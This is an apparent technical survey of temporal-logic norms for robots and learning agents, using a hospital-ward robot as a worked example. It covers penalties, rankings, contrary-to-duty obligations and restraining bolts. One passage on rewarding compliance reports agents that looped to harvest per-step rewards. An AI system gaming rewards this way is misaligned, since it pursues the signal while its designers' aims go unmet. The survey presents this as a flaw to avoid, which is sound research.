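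In the second test, vacuuming up a puddle would damage the robot, but the puddle dries up within three steps. The penalty for waiting is $1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701$, and the penalty for vacuuming is 200, so the robot waits. If the person makes a mess in the other room in the meantime, the robot cleans that up.

The third test replaces the puddle with broken glass, which doesn't go away and injures the person whenever they enter the room. The person changes rooms with probability 0.125 per step, so ignoring the glass for even one step carries a penalty of at least $1 + 40{,}000 \times 0.125 = 5{,}001$. The robot therefore vacuums up the glass, accepting the damage and a penalty of 200.

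In the last test, the robot can also warn the person, who is on the phone. The norm against interrupting is an ordering norm, because the robot may talk only after the person has stopped. For each person, the formula is

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\neg \mathit{talk}\;\mathbf{U}\;\neg \mathit{talking})$$

The robot needs one step to reach the person, who is still on the phone after that step with probability 0.8. Warning them and then leaving the glass on the floor forever costs

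$$5 \times 0.99 \times 0.8 + \frac{1}{1-0.99} = 3.96 + 100 = 103.96$$

This is less than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot interrupts the call and leaves the glass where it is. Almost all of the total comes from the dirty floor, and the broken ordering norm contributes less than 4.

The formula uses strong until, so if the person never stops talking, the robot breaks the norm even if it stays silent. Weak until would match the English norm better.

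These tests show that the planner correctly computes what the weights imply. They are weaker evidence that the weights are right, since Kasenberg and Scheutz chose both the weights and the situations.

### The falling patient in numbers

Suppose the hospital gives the ward rule a weight of 5 and the norm against falls a weight of 100. The robot has to hold the patient for four steps, and $\gamma$ is again 0.99. The costs depend on whether *t* means "is touching" or "starts touching":

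| Plan | "Is touching" | "Starts touching" |
|---|---|---|
| Take hold immediately | 19.7 | 5 |
| Disinfect first, while she falls | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Wait, then lift her with the dirty gripper | 117.1 | 102.9 |

The planner now chooses to catch her under either definition. When it suspends the ward rule, the automaton stays in *waiting*, so the robot still has to disinfect before it touches the next patient. A hospital would usually want this after an emergency.

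But staying in *waiting* also means that the software has to suspend the norm again at each later step of the same touch if *t* is still true. Over four steps, the total penalty is $5 \times (1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 + 0.9703) \approx 19.7$. If *t* is true only when contact starts, the robot incurs the penalty of 5 once.

This difference can reverse the decision even when the hospital's weights stay the same. Suppose the robot has to hold the patient for 60 steps until a nurse arrives. With "is touching", the penalty for this is about 226, more than the 98 for letting her fall, so the robot doesn't catch her. With "starts touching", the penalty is still 5, so the robot catches her.

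Doubling the logging rate has a similar effect. The software then records the four-step touch as eight steps, which raises its cost from about 19.7 to 38.6, while the cost with "starts touching" remains 5.

A weight is the penalty applied each time a violation is counted, so the designer can't set it sensibly without knowing how many times an ordinary violation will be counted. Counting every step makes sense when a violation gets worse as it continues, as when a patient lies on the floor. With a dirty gripper, most of the harm probably comes from the initial contact, so "starts touching" is the better atom. If the designer keeps "is touching", the weight for falls has to exceed about 510 to make the robot hold on for as long as necessary, because suspending the ward rule forever adds a total penalty of 500 and the fall comes two steps later.

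Later systems count violations differently. *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) revises the method so that each norm is either satisfied or not over the whole run. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) trains agents by trial and error and subtracts a penalty for each violation. After a violation, its software resets the automaton. For a norm such as "no touching until disinfected", the automaton returns to its previous state, so a continuing violation incurs a penalty at every step.

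The table gives the number of charges for runs in which the robot never disinfects:

| Run | Suspension (2018) | Once per norm (2020) | Reset (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One four-step touch, "is touching" | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| One four-step touch, "starts touching" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forty separate touches, "starts touching" | 40 | 1 | 40 |

Penalizing the robot only once per norm removes the problem with long touches, but the designer then needs a separate norm for each patient. The same is true of any norm that the robot can break only once.

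### Ranks instead of weights

With weighted norms, enough small violations can always outweigh a large one. A lexicographic ranking prevents this by comparing two plans on the most important norms first and moving to the next rank only if they tie, just as alphabetical order depends on the second letters of two words only if the first letters are the same.

In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) rank LTL formulas on finite traces in this way. They call the formulas values, and each rank can contain several. They compare plans within a rank in two ways. In the qualitative comparison, one plan is better if it satisfies every value the other does and at least one more. The quantitative comparison counts how many values each plan satisfies. If the ward rule and the norm against falls share a rank, catching the patient and disinfecting first are incomparable qualitatively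 and tie quantitatively, so the hospital still has to decide which norm ranks higher.

Grandi and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot that is delivering blood and finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which is annoying and, near the operating theatre, dangerous. Avoiding danger ranks first and avoiding annoyance second. The robot's own goals, to arrive and to arrive without delay, have an adjustable rank. If they rank third, the robot asks the person to move. For an urgent delivery, the hospital can raise them to second, and the robot then sounds the horn, except near the theatre. Grandi and colleagues recommend never ranking the goals first, so that safety always overrides them.

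Weights and ranks can lead to different decisions about the ward rule. Suppose the nearest dispenser is empty, and going to the next one would make the robot late for eight calls. The penalty is 5 for a dirty touch and 1 for each late call. With weights, the late calls add up to a penalty of nearly 8, so the robot skips disinfection. If the ward rule ranks above punctuality, the robot disinfects, even if that makes it late for 800 calls.

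Which result is better depends on the hospital's priorities. The designer can ask the staff how many late calls they would accept to avoid one dirty touch. A weight can represent their answer if they give a number, but if they say that no number would be too many, the designer needs a rank instead. People will probably answer differently for different pairs of norms, so it's useful that Kasenberg and colleagues allow both ranks between groups of norms and weights within each group.

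Ranking also has a weakness when a formula can only be true or false. Suppose the hospital ranks the norm against falls first, a single ward rule covering the whole shift second, and punctuality third. At 9:00 the robot catches a falling patient with a dirty gripper. The ward rule is now false whatever the robot does next, so all plans tie on it and the robot uses punctuality to break the tie. It then has no reason to disinfect for the rest of the shift. A separate formula for each patient would help. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their system is less suited to values that a plan can satisfy to a degree.

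Ranks make decisions easier to explain. When one plan beats another, a single value or set of values always decides between them, so the robot can name it. Kasenberg and colleagues also use ranks to answer "why" questions. If a nurse asks why the robot touched a patient without disinfecting, the software adds "no touching without disinfecting" as a new norm above all the others and plans again. In the best run it then finds, the patient falls, and the robot can cite that as its reason. Their algorithm answers these questions only for worlds without chance.

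### Can weights imitate a ranking?

Weights can give higher norms strict priority over lower ones if each norm is penalized at most once and outcomes are certain. Kasenberg and colleagues point out that a designer could give each higher norm a weight greater than the sum of all the lower ones. This isn't enough when penalties repeat. In the vacuum-cleaner tests, damage to the robot has a weight of 200, well above the $1 + 5$ for the two lower norms, but suspending those two forever adds up to a penalty of 600, which can outweigh the damage.

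Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) write in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that, in general, no set of weights is equivalent to a strict priority order. If violations can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, no finite weight is large enough for every difference in a higher norm to outweigh the differences in lower ones. They also say that weights depend heavily on the situation and are easy to misinterpret. Their planner, for self-driving cars, rounds each violation to one of a limited number of levels and combines the levels into a single number, with the most important rule in the leading digits.

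The same idea would work on the ward if the hospital counted up to 15 violations of each norm:

$$256 \times \text{falls} + 16 \times \text{dirty touches} + \text{late calls}$$

Fifteen dirty touches and fifteen late calls add up to 255, which is less than the 256 for one fall. An ordinary planner can minimise this total, and the resulting plan follows the ranking. But sixteen dirty touches would count as much as one fall, so the designer has to set the weights far enough apart to allow for the number of times each norm could be broken.

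Inferring a ranking from weights is also unsafe. Neufeld and colleagues compute the smallest penalties that make a learning agent follow a given ranking. The agent is a merchant who collects wood and ore in a simulated landscape. Its most important norm, which is also about order, is to reach the market before sunset, and its second is to avoid dangerous areas. The penalty is 15.5 for violating the first and 57.5 for violating the second. The merchant still crosses one dangerous area to reach the market in time, and avoids another that would have led to more resources. The higher norm presumably needs a smaller penalty because the merchant earns money at the market anyway, whereas the penalty for the lower norm has to outweigh that income.

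### When outcomes are uncertain

A strict ranking of norms is harder to defend when violations are a matter of chance. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. Any trip carries some risk of a collision, so under a strict ranking the car never leaves the garage. Similarly, if the norm against falls ranks first on the ward and a robot's presence in a room makes a fall slightly more likely, the robot will stay out of the room.

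Their remedy is a softer ranking. They score each trained agent by adding its reward to its compliance with each norm, with compliance weighted by $b^k$ for a norm at level *k*, where higher levels are more important. A very large *b* makes the ranking strict, while a small *b* lets a big improvement on a lower norm make up for doing slightly worse on a higher one. They then search for the penalties that produce the best score.

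The tests used the video game *Pac-Man*. In one version, the agent must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100, and a lower-priority norm forbids it to eat any ghosts except blue ones. As *b* increased, the agent complied slightly better with the first norm and considerably worse with the second. In a harder version, the lower-priority norm forbids eating any ghost, so the two norms conflict. With the better of two learning methods, the agent broke the first norm in 3.6% of games and the second about once per game, which is roughly as often as it must to obey the first. Without norms, the agent broke the first in 73% of games and the second 3.6 times per game.

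*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) relaxes the ranking differently. It uses rulebooks, in which each rule measures how badly a run violates it and some pairs of rules may be unranked. One run is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a more important rule that it violates less. Because the rules measure degrees, forty dirty touches can count as worse than one. The drawback, as Halder and colleagues note, is that several plans can be incomparable, so choosing between them requires some other criterion.

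By contrast, *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) ranks several costs but treats the temporal-logic formula as a requirement, which suits a norm with no exceptions. If the formula contained the ward rule, the robot could never use a dirty gripper to catch the patient.

One ranking may not suit every situation either. *ScenicRules* (2026) compares ranked driving rules with people's preferences between pairs of trajectories in 92 scenarios. Rankings made for particular scenarios matched those preferences better than a single ranking for all scenarios. A hospital may also need different rankings for an emergency room and an isolation ward.

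### Discounting future violations

Kasenberg and Scheutz discount later violations so that the cost of an infinite run stays finite, and they call the validity of doing so "debatable". If the robot takes ten steps per second, an injury one minute away is 600 steps away. At $\gamma = 0.99$, its cost falls from 40,000 to about 96, less than the 200 for damage to the robot now.

Discounting also favors delay. Suppose the falling patient will hit the floor in three steps instead of two, so the robot has one step to spare. Taking hold immediately gives a penalty of 19.7, and waiting one step first gives 19.5, so the robot waits. Even a 1% risk of being too late would cancel this difference, but if the model leaves out that risk, the robot delays for no good reason.

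The choice of $\gamma$ can also change which norm the robot breaks. In the phone-call test, raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.995 increases the penalty for leaving the glass on the floor forever from 100 to 200. Warning the person then carries a total penalty of 203.98, so the robot would vacuum up the glass and damage itself instead.

Kasenberg and Scheutz consider two alternatives. Planning only up to a fixed horizon is similarly short-sighted, because it ignores everything after the horizon. Minimising the average cost per step treats all times equally, but a single dirty touch in an infinite run has an average cost of zero, so temporary violations would not matter. They suggest that a hybrid might work better. The 2020 revision adds up violations without a discount, which is possible because it counts each norm only once, but this means it treats one dirty touch the same as forty.

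### Many norms and an unknown ward

The method's time and memory requirements grow exponentially with the number of norms. Ten norms allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations of "keep" and "suspend" for every ordinary action, in addition to the automaton states in the product. Kasenberg and Scheutz propose identifying the norms likely to be relevant and planning with only those.

For the ward rule, the designer can avoid the extra choices. Suspending the rule helps only when the robot would otherwise enter *violated*, so the software can suspend it automatically at exactly those steps. The reset in Neufeld and colleagues works in essentially this way, and it also avoids overestimating small risks during planning. But the automaton states still multiply, and computing the merchant's two penalties took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

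The *Pac-Man* system handles larger problems by replacing the table of states with a neural network. Ten automata with three states each would multiply the size of a table by 59,049, but they add only thirty inputs to a network. Finding the penalties is still slow. Neufeld and colleagues tried 100 settings for each set of norms and trained five agents for each setting. The longest training runs took about five hours per agent on one processor core, so the search for one set of norms could take roughly 2,500 hours of processor time. Unlike the exact computation, the search doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow a given ranking.

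Kasenberg and Scheutz also assume that the robot knows the probability of every outcome, which they concede is rarely true in practice. On the ward, the robot has to estimate how likely a swaying patient is to fall. If a fall has a penalty of 100 and a dirty touch has a penalty of 5, as it does with "starts touching", the robot should take hold of her when the chance of a fall is above about 5%. With "is touching", the penalty for the touch is 19.7 and the threshold is about 20%. The robot would then take hold of her if it estimated the chance at 30% but not if it estimated 10%, whereas with "starts touching" it would do so at either estimate.

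Other people add to the uncertainty, since a nurse might reach the patient first. The 2022 ranking method assumes a single agent in a deterministic world. *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, a follow-up by Grandi, Lorini and Parker, extends the method to settings with other agents and compares optimistic and pessimistic ways of evaluating a plan. An optimistic robot would disinfect and count on the nurse to catch the patient, while a pessimistic one would catch the patient itself.

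An agent that learns by trial and error doesn't need to know the probabilities in advance, but it has to break its norms many times to learn the consequences. A hospital can allow that only in a simulator, where the programmer has to choose how often patients fall.

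## What temporal logic leaves out of a norm

An LTL formula separates the runs that comply with a norm from those that don't. But people also use norms to work out what a robot may do and what it must do after breaking a rule. Researchers disagree about whether LTL can also represent these permissions and obligations, and their best-known exchange concerns an invented privacy law.

### Governatori's privacy law

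Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that LTL might not be suitable for real-life norms. The example is a fictional law based on Australian privacy legislation:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Anybody who collects it illegally is excused if they destroy it before accessing it.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information.

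Let *C* stand for having a court order, *A* for collecting personal information, *B* for destroying it unread, and *D* for collecting medical information. A company without a court order collects both kinds of information, then destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses the company for collecting the personal information, but the company never had permission to collect it. Section 3 therefore still prohibited collecting the medical information, and the company has broken the law. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and they all agreed that the company had broken the law.

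Governatori uses "always" to translate prohibitions, so "*A* is forbidden" becomes $\mathbf{G}\neg A$. Deontic logics usually define "permitted" as "not forbidden", and the negation of $\mathbf{G}\neg A$ is $\mathbf{F}A$, so "*A* is permitted" becomes "*A* will eventually happen".

Section 2 needs more work, because it applies only after a violation. The obvious condition, $\mathbf{G}\neg A \wedge A$, is a contradiction, since *A* can't happen now and also never happen. Governatori therefore defines a new operator. The formula $\varphi \otimes \psi$ is true if $\varphi$ is always true, or if $\varphi$ is false at some step and $\psi$ is true then or later. The law becomes four formulas:

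| Formula | Intended meaning |
|---|---|
| N1: $\neg C \rightarrow (\neg A \otimes B)$ | Without a court order, *A* is forbidden, and *B* makes up for it |
| N2: $C \rightarrow \mathbf{F}A$ | With a court order, *A* is permitted |
| N3: $\mathbf{G}\neg A \rightarrow \mathbf{G}\neg D$ | If *A* is forbidden, so is *D* |
| N4: $\mathbf{F}A \rightarrow \mathbf{F}D$ | If *A* is permitted, so is *D* |

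In the company's run, *A* and *D* happen at one step and *B* at the next. N1 is true because *B* follows *A*, N2 because there is no court order, and N4 because *D* happens.

The translation goes wrong at N3. Its condition should mean that the law forbids collecting personal information, but it means that nobody collects any. Since the company did collect some, the condition is false, and N3 is true whatever the company does with medical information. Under this translation, breaking section 1 exempts the company from section 3, and the run satisfies all four formulas although it is illegal.

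### The reply from Alechina, Dastani and Logan

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation, not in LTL. "Permitted" doesn't mean "will eventually happen". N2, for instance, requires everybody with a court order to collect personal information. They instead describe the runs directly, in standard LTL:

| Runs | Formula |
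|---|---|
| Fully compliant | $\mathbf{G}(C \vee (\neg C \wedge \neg A \wedge \neg D))$ |
| Weakly compliant | $\mathbf{F}(\neg C \wedge A) \wedge \mathbf{G}((\neg C \wedge A) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}B) \wedge \mathbf{G}(\neg C \rightarrow \neg D)$ |
| Violating | $\mathbf{F}(\neg C \wedge (D \vee (A \wedge \neg\mathbf{F}B)))$ |

In a weakly compliant run, the company illegally collects personal information at least once but makes up for every illegal collection later. Each possible run belongs to exactly one of the three classes. The company's run is violating because *D* happens without a court order.

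Alechina and colleagues also point out that *B* would be better expressed as an ordering norm, "no reading until destroyed", and that a real law would set a time limit. With $\mathbf{F}B$, the company could destroy the information decades later and still comply, and one act of destruction would satisfy the norm for every earlier collection.

### What each side establishes

Governatori had anticipated this kind of reply. He argued that people would have to work out which possible runs are legal before they could write formulas to fit them, so they would learn nothing new by checking the same runs against those formulas.

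The objection about checking doesn't apply to the three formulas. Alechina and colleagues derived them from the law, not from one company's runs, so they can catch violations by companies that nobody had in mind. But the objection about reasoning does apply, because section 3 depends on a permission, and somebody had to work out that this permission exists exactly when *C* is true. If a new law let people consent to the collection of their personal information, section 3 would automatically extend that permission to medical information, but somebody would have to find and change every *C* in the formulas.

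In *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld (2023) distinguishes explicit from implicit representations of a norm. An explicit representation is a formula that means "*p* is obligatory", while an implicit one describes the runs that comply with the norm.

Neufeld proves that LTL cannot explicitly represent obligations. Suppose a formula *O* means "*p* is obligatory" and is true in exactly the runs that comply with that obligation. Take a run in which *O* is true. It also complies with "*p* is not obligatory", because nobody can violate the absence of a duty. By the same standard, $\neg O$ must be true in that run too, which is a contradiction.

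The proof assumes that one formula has to both express the obligation and test for compliance. A designer who only needs to test for compliance can drop the first requirement, so the proof doesn't rule out using $\neg t\,\mathbf{W}\,d$ for the ward rule. Alechina and colleagues are therefore right that LTL can specify compliance with the privacy law, and Governatori is right that the formulas don't contain the norms they were derived from.

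### A repair duty for the ward robot

Suppose the hospital adds that if the robot has touched a patient with a dirty gripper, it must disinfect at once and report the touch. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only once the robot has broken another norm. Let *r* stand for reporting, and suppose that disinfecting takes one step. The two norms are

$$P = \mathbf{G}(t \rightarrow \mathit{clean})$$

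$$Q = \mathbf{G}\big((t \wedge \neg\mathit{clean}) \rightarrow (\bigcirc d \wedge \mathbf{F}r)\big)$$

The "next" in *Q* should be the strong one, because a run that ends straight after a dirty touch leaves the repair undone. If the gripper starts out dirty, the verdicts are:

| Run | *P* | *Q* | *P* ∧ *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d*, *t* | yes | yes | yes |
| *t*, *d*, *r* (repaired) | no | yes | no |
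| *t*, idle, idle (unrepaired) | no | no | no |

The repaired run and the unrepaired run both violate the conjunction, so it gives a robot that has already touched the patient no reason to disinfect or report. $P \wedge Q$ is equivalent to *P*, since *Q* only restricts runs that break *P*. Neufeld proves this for contrary-to-duty obligations in general, provided the primary norm doesn't interact with any others.

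If the specification also accepts repaired runs, it becomes "*P* or *Q*", which is equivalent to *Q*, so it no longer enforces the primary norm. The robot may then touch forty patients with a dirty gripper, as long as it disinfects and reports each time.

This is acceptable for some norms, such as the privacy law, under which destroying the information makes amends for collecting it. Neufeld contrasts this with a standard example from deontic logic, in which you must not murder, but if you do, you must do it gently, and murdering gently is still much worse than not murdering. The ward rule is closer to this example, because disinfecting the gripper afterwards doesn't remove any contamination from the patient.

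The designer therefore has to add a preference between runs. Alechina and colleagues use three classes, preferring runs that satisfy *P*, then runs that satisfy only *Q*, then the rest. But as with the ranked norms earlier, once *P* is false, further dirty touches make no difference if the robot repairs them. It's better to give each norm its own penalty and apply it at every breach. With 5 for a dirty touch and 20 for a missing repair, a clean run has a total penalty of 0, a run with one repaired touch 5, one with two repaired touches 10, and one with an unrepaired touch 25.

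The hospital also has to decide what triggers the repair duty. Governatori distinguishes duties that follow from an act from duties that follow from a violation. *Q* follows from the act, so the robot has to report dirty touches even when the hospital permits them in emergencies. Many hospitals would probably want that. If this one doesn't, the designer has to restrict *Q* to touches outside emergencies.

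### Permissions and exceptions

Let *e* stand for "there is an emergency", and suppose the robot may touch patients with a dirty gripper in an emergency. If the designer follows N2 and writes $\mathbf{G}(e \rightarrow \mathbf{F}(t \wedge \neg\mathit{clean}))$, the formula requires a dirty touch in every emergency, which contradicts *P*.

Describing the runs that comply with the permission doesn't help either. No run can violate a permission, so its formula is "true". Adding "true" to *P* changes nothing, so *P* still forbids the robot from catching a falling patient with a dirty gripper.

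The designer has to change the prohibition itself:

$$P' = \mathbf{G}\big((t \wedge \neg e) \rightarrow \mathit{clean}\big)$$

Governatori uses the same technique in N1, where the condition $\neg C$ encodes the exception for the court order. According to Neufeld, writing every exception into a norm may be tedious, but it is possible.

Permissions that depend on other permissions are easier to get wrong. Suppose that whenever the robot may touch patients with a dirty gripper, it may also enter the isolation room without its protective cover. Let *u* stand for entering uncovered. A formula modelled on N3 would forbid *u* only in runs without any dirty touch. If the robot broke the norm against dirty touches on an ordinary day, the formula would then allow it to enter uncovered. The correct formula is $\mathbf{G}(u \rightarrow e)$, which repeats the condition *e* under which dirty touches are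 permitted. If the hospital adds another exception to the ward rule, the designer has to change both formulas.

$P'$ also doesn't show whether the hospital deliberately permitted dirty touches in emergencies or just never considered that case. This matters if the hospital later bans all dirty touches in the isolation ward. If the permission were explicit, the designer would see that the new ban conflicts with it and ask which should take precedence.

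### Generating formulas from norms

*On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, examines how far LTL constraints can make a learning agent comply with norms. Neufeld's dissertation includes this work, along with an algorithm that derives LTL formulas from a set of norms. The designer writes the norms in defeasible deontic logic, which has operators for obligation and lets exceptions override general rules. For every combination of true and false atoms, a theorem prover works out which obligations apply and whether the facts meet them. If the facts don't meet them, the algorithm adds "never be in this state" to the formula.

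In Neufeld's example, one norm is to save electricity when a room is empty, and under another rule, having the lights off counts as saving electricity. The atoms "on" and "empty" have four combinations, and only having the lights on in an empty room violates the norm, so the resulting formula is $\mathbf{G}\neg(\mathit{on} \wedge \mathit{empty})$.

For the ward rule with its emergency exception, the atoms *t*, *clean* and *e* give eight combinations. The only bad one is a touch with a dirty gripper outside an emergency, so the algorithm should produce $P'$. But Neufeld's printed formula lists only the atoms that are true in each bad state. Here it would list only *t*, so the robot could never touch anybody. The designer has to include the false atoms as well.

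The algorithm has several limitations:

- It judges states one at a time, so it can represent an order only through an atom such as *clean*.
- The number of combinations doubles with each atom, and twenty atoms give about a million.
- It describes an action by the states before and after it, which doesn't always identify the action. Suppose a car must sound its horn when an oncoming driver swerves. "Swerving now but not at the next step" is also true if the driver recovers without any warning, and it is false if the horn has no effect.
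- The formulas omit the reasons behind the norms. In one example, a norm to be environmentally friendly becomes a formula about collecting wood, with no mention of deforestation.

Contrary-to-duty obligations also remain a problem. Neufeld gives the merchant from the earlier tests two norms. It must avoid dangerous areas, and if it is in one, it must negotiate by handing over its goods. The full-compliance formula keeps the merchant near its home, because it can't reach the market without entering a dangerous area. The weak-compliance formula lets it walk through both dangerous areas, although it could avoid one of them. Neufeld worked out these results by hand instead of training an agent.

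### Why rewarding compliance can backfire

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) attaches LTL formulas to an agent that learns by trial and error. The agent receives a separate extra reward for satisfying each formula, so the designer can treat a primary norm and its repair duty separately.

The difficulty is that a conditional norm is also satisfied when its condition is false. "If you are at a tree, don't take wood" is satisfied everywhere except at trees, so the agent receives the reward at almost every step. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, show what can happen as a result. Their merchant earns 50 points for extracting wood or ore and 100 for each item it delivers to the market. It also earns *r* points for every step at which it isn't breaking the norm. It starts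 in a dangerous area and has three options:

- Fight its way out, obey the norm and deliver only ore.
- Fight its way out, break the norm and deliver both wood and ore.
- Stay and keep trying to escape, which always fails. After 15 attempts it loses 50 points.

By staying, the merchant collects *r* for 15 steps instead of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, *r* must be above 103.1 for obeying to be better than breaking the norm, but below 60.0 for obeying to be better than staying, so no value of *r* works. In the experiments, agents did get stuck in cycles to collect more of these rewards.

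A ward robot rewarded for keeping *P* would earn points for every step it spends in the corridor, and could increase its total by extending its shift.

### Normative restraining bolts

Neufeld and colleagues solve this by penalizing violations instead of rewarding compliance. For the ward rule, the violation is $\mathbf{F}(t \wedge \neg\mathit{clean})$, with a penalty of, say, 5. A robot in the corridor then receives neither reward nor penalty from the norm.

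An exception is written as a separate formula with a reward that cancels the penalty for breaking the norm. The formula for emergencies is $\mathbf{F}(t \wedge \neg\mathit{clean} \wedge e)$, and its reward is 5 because the penalty is 5. The reward has to match the penalty. If it were 6, the robot would gain a point every time it touched something while unclean in an emergency.

In the test, the merchant's two norms carried penalties of 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over its goods when attacked there. The program forced the merchant to keep moving towards the market, which took it through the first dangerous area. It handed over its goods there and then avoided the second area, although the route through it offered more resources. The merchant avoids the second area only because the software resets the automaton after each violation. Neither of the two LTL formulas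 for these norms produces this behaviour.

The designer had to find these penalties by trial and error. The 2025 version by Neufeld and colleagues computes them. Here it gives 2.9 and 67.7, and the merchant behaves the same way. They also prove that the best policy under the computed penalties minimizes violations in order of the norms' priority, with later violations counting for less.

In another test, the merchant was banned from taking wood, with a penalty of 88.1, but after 15 steps a permission came into force that let it take wood when it was carrying none. The merchant left the first tree alone, took wood from the second once the permission applied, and obeyed the ban from then on. The software learns a separate value function for each norm, so it can add or suspend a norm it has already learned without retraining the agent.

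The later *Pac-Man* experiments by Neufeld and colleagues show how an agent can get a permission wrong without violating anything. The agent must not eat ghosts, except blue ones. They trained it with two standard methods for neural networks, deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimization (PPO):

| Agent | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Permitted ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|
| DQN without norms | 1.85 | 1.85 |
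| DQN with norms | 0.05 | 1.90 |
| PPO without norms | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| PPO with norms | 0.02 | 0.73 |

The PPO agent committed fewer violations, but it also did little of what the permission allowed. Neufeld and colleagues think it probably had trouble using the information it received to tell the ghosts apart. A ward robot with the same fault would have an excellent compliance record but hesitate to catch a falling patient, so tests should also count how often the robot uses a permission when it needs to.

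### Duties with deadlines

Neufeld and colleagues distinguish two kinds of obligation with a deadline. A maintenance obligation requires something to stay true until the deadline, while an achievement obligation requires something to become true before it.

The ward rule fits both descriptions. "Don't touch until you have disinfected" is a maintenance obligation that ends with disinfection. "Disinfect before you touch" is an achievement obligation whose deadline is the first touch. If *s* marks the start of the shift, both have the same violation formula:

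$$\mathbf{F}\big(s \wedge (\neg d\,\mathbf{U}\,t)\big)$$

The automaton returns to its previous state after the robot violates a maintenance obligation, but to its initial state after the robot violates an achievement obligation, where it stays until the next *s*. In the run "*s*, *t*, *t*, *t*", the robot therefore incurs three penalties under the maintenance reading and one under the achievement reading. The formula doesn't determine whether the robot still has a duty after the first touch, so the designer has to specify this separately. The maintenance reading is the right one for the ward.

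### Logics with an operator for "ought"

Some logics combine temporal operators with deontic ones. In Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, the formula $\mathsf{O}_a[a]\varphi$ means that agent *a* ought to see to it that $\varphi$ is true. With this operator the ward rule can be

$$(\mathsf{O}_a[a]\neg t)\;\mathbf{U}\;d$$

This formula means that the robot has a duty not to touch anybody, and that the duty lasts until it disinfects. It can be true in the run "*t*, *d*", because the robot has the duty even while it is breaking it. The LTL formula $\neg t\,\mathbf{U}\,d$ is false in that run. The logic can also express the sentences that caused trouble in LTL:

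- **Repair:** $\mathbf{G}\big((t \wedge \mathsf{O}_a[a]\neg t) \rightarrow \bigcirc\,\mathsf{O}_a[a]d\big)$. If the robot touches somebody when it ought not to, it ought to disinfect at the next step.
- **Linked permissions:** $\mathbf{G}\big(\neg\mathsf{O}_a[a]\neg t \rightarrow \neg\mathsf{O}_a[a]\neg u\big)$. Whenever the robot may touch, it may also enter uncovered.

The arguments of "until" can also end up in the wrong order, as in Rong and Ding's example of a borrower who must pay interest (*p*) until repaying the loan (*q*). They write this as $\mathsf{U}(q, \mathsf{O}_a[a]p)$, but by their own definition of "until", the condition that lasts comes first, so the formula should be $\mathsf{U}(\mathsf{O}_a[a]p, q)$. Their "until" is also strong, so the corrected formula implies that the borrower will eventually repay.

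Rong and Ding prove that a program can always determine whether a formula in their logic is satisfiable. For a closely related logic, checking satisfiability takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. They don't provide a planner, and their "ought" doesn't measure how bad a violation is, so a robot would still need penalties or ranks to choose between two imperfect runs.

### When plain LTL is enough

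Plain LTL is enough for an ordering norm if the robot can always keep the norm, if atoms can describe all its exceptions, and if no other norm depends on what it permits. Otherwise the designer needs to add something:

| Situation | What to add | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot must make up for a violation | A separate formula and penalty for the repair | A repaired run should cost more than a clean one and less than an unrepaired one |
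| The robot may skip X in some cases | A condition in the prohibition | The formula should accept an emergency both with and without a dirty touch |
| One permission depends on another | The same condition in both formulas | Breaking one norm should not make it legal to break the other |
| The robot learns by trial and error | Penalties for violations, not rewards for compliance | An idle robot should gain nothing from the norm |
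| The norms change often | A set of rules in a deontic logic, from which software generates the formulas | After each change, the new formulas should still give the right verdicts on the old test runs |

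## Learning the order from demonstrations

In the methods so far, somebody has to write each norm down. A robot could instead infer the norms by watching nurses work. Required orderings are difficult to infer because a demonstration shows that a nurse disinfected her hands before touching the patient, but not that she had to. If she also looked at the clock before disinfecting, that habit would look the same as the rule in the recording.

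### How much a constant order proves

Suppose demonstrators perform a task's ten actions in random order. Ten actions form 45 pairs. Each later demonstration repeats a pair's order from the first with probability 1/2, so the expected number of pairs with the same order in all *n* demonstrations is $45/2^{n-1}$. That is 22.5 pairs after two demonstrations, about 2.8 after five and about 0.09 after ten. If people acted at random, ten demonstrations would rule out nearly every accidental order.

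But people have habits. Suppose the nurse always does X before Y if a rule requires it, and does so with probability *h* on each visit if there is no rule. After *n* visits in which X came first, the odds in favour of a rule are $1/h^n$ times what they were at the start:

| *h* | 5 visits | 10 visits | 50 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32 | 1,024 | about $10^{15}$ |
| 95% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 13 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

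If the nurse would look at the clock first even without a norm, observing fifty visits provides no evidence that one exists. Watching other nurses helps only if their habits differ, and people who trained together may share habits. An order can also be constant because no other is possible. Nobody can take off a glove before putting it on, so that order needs no norm.

### Obligations for single states

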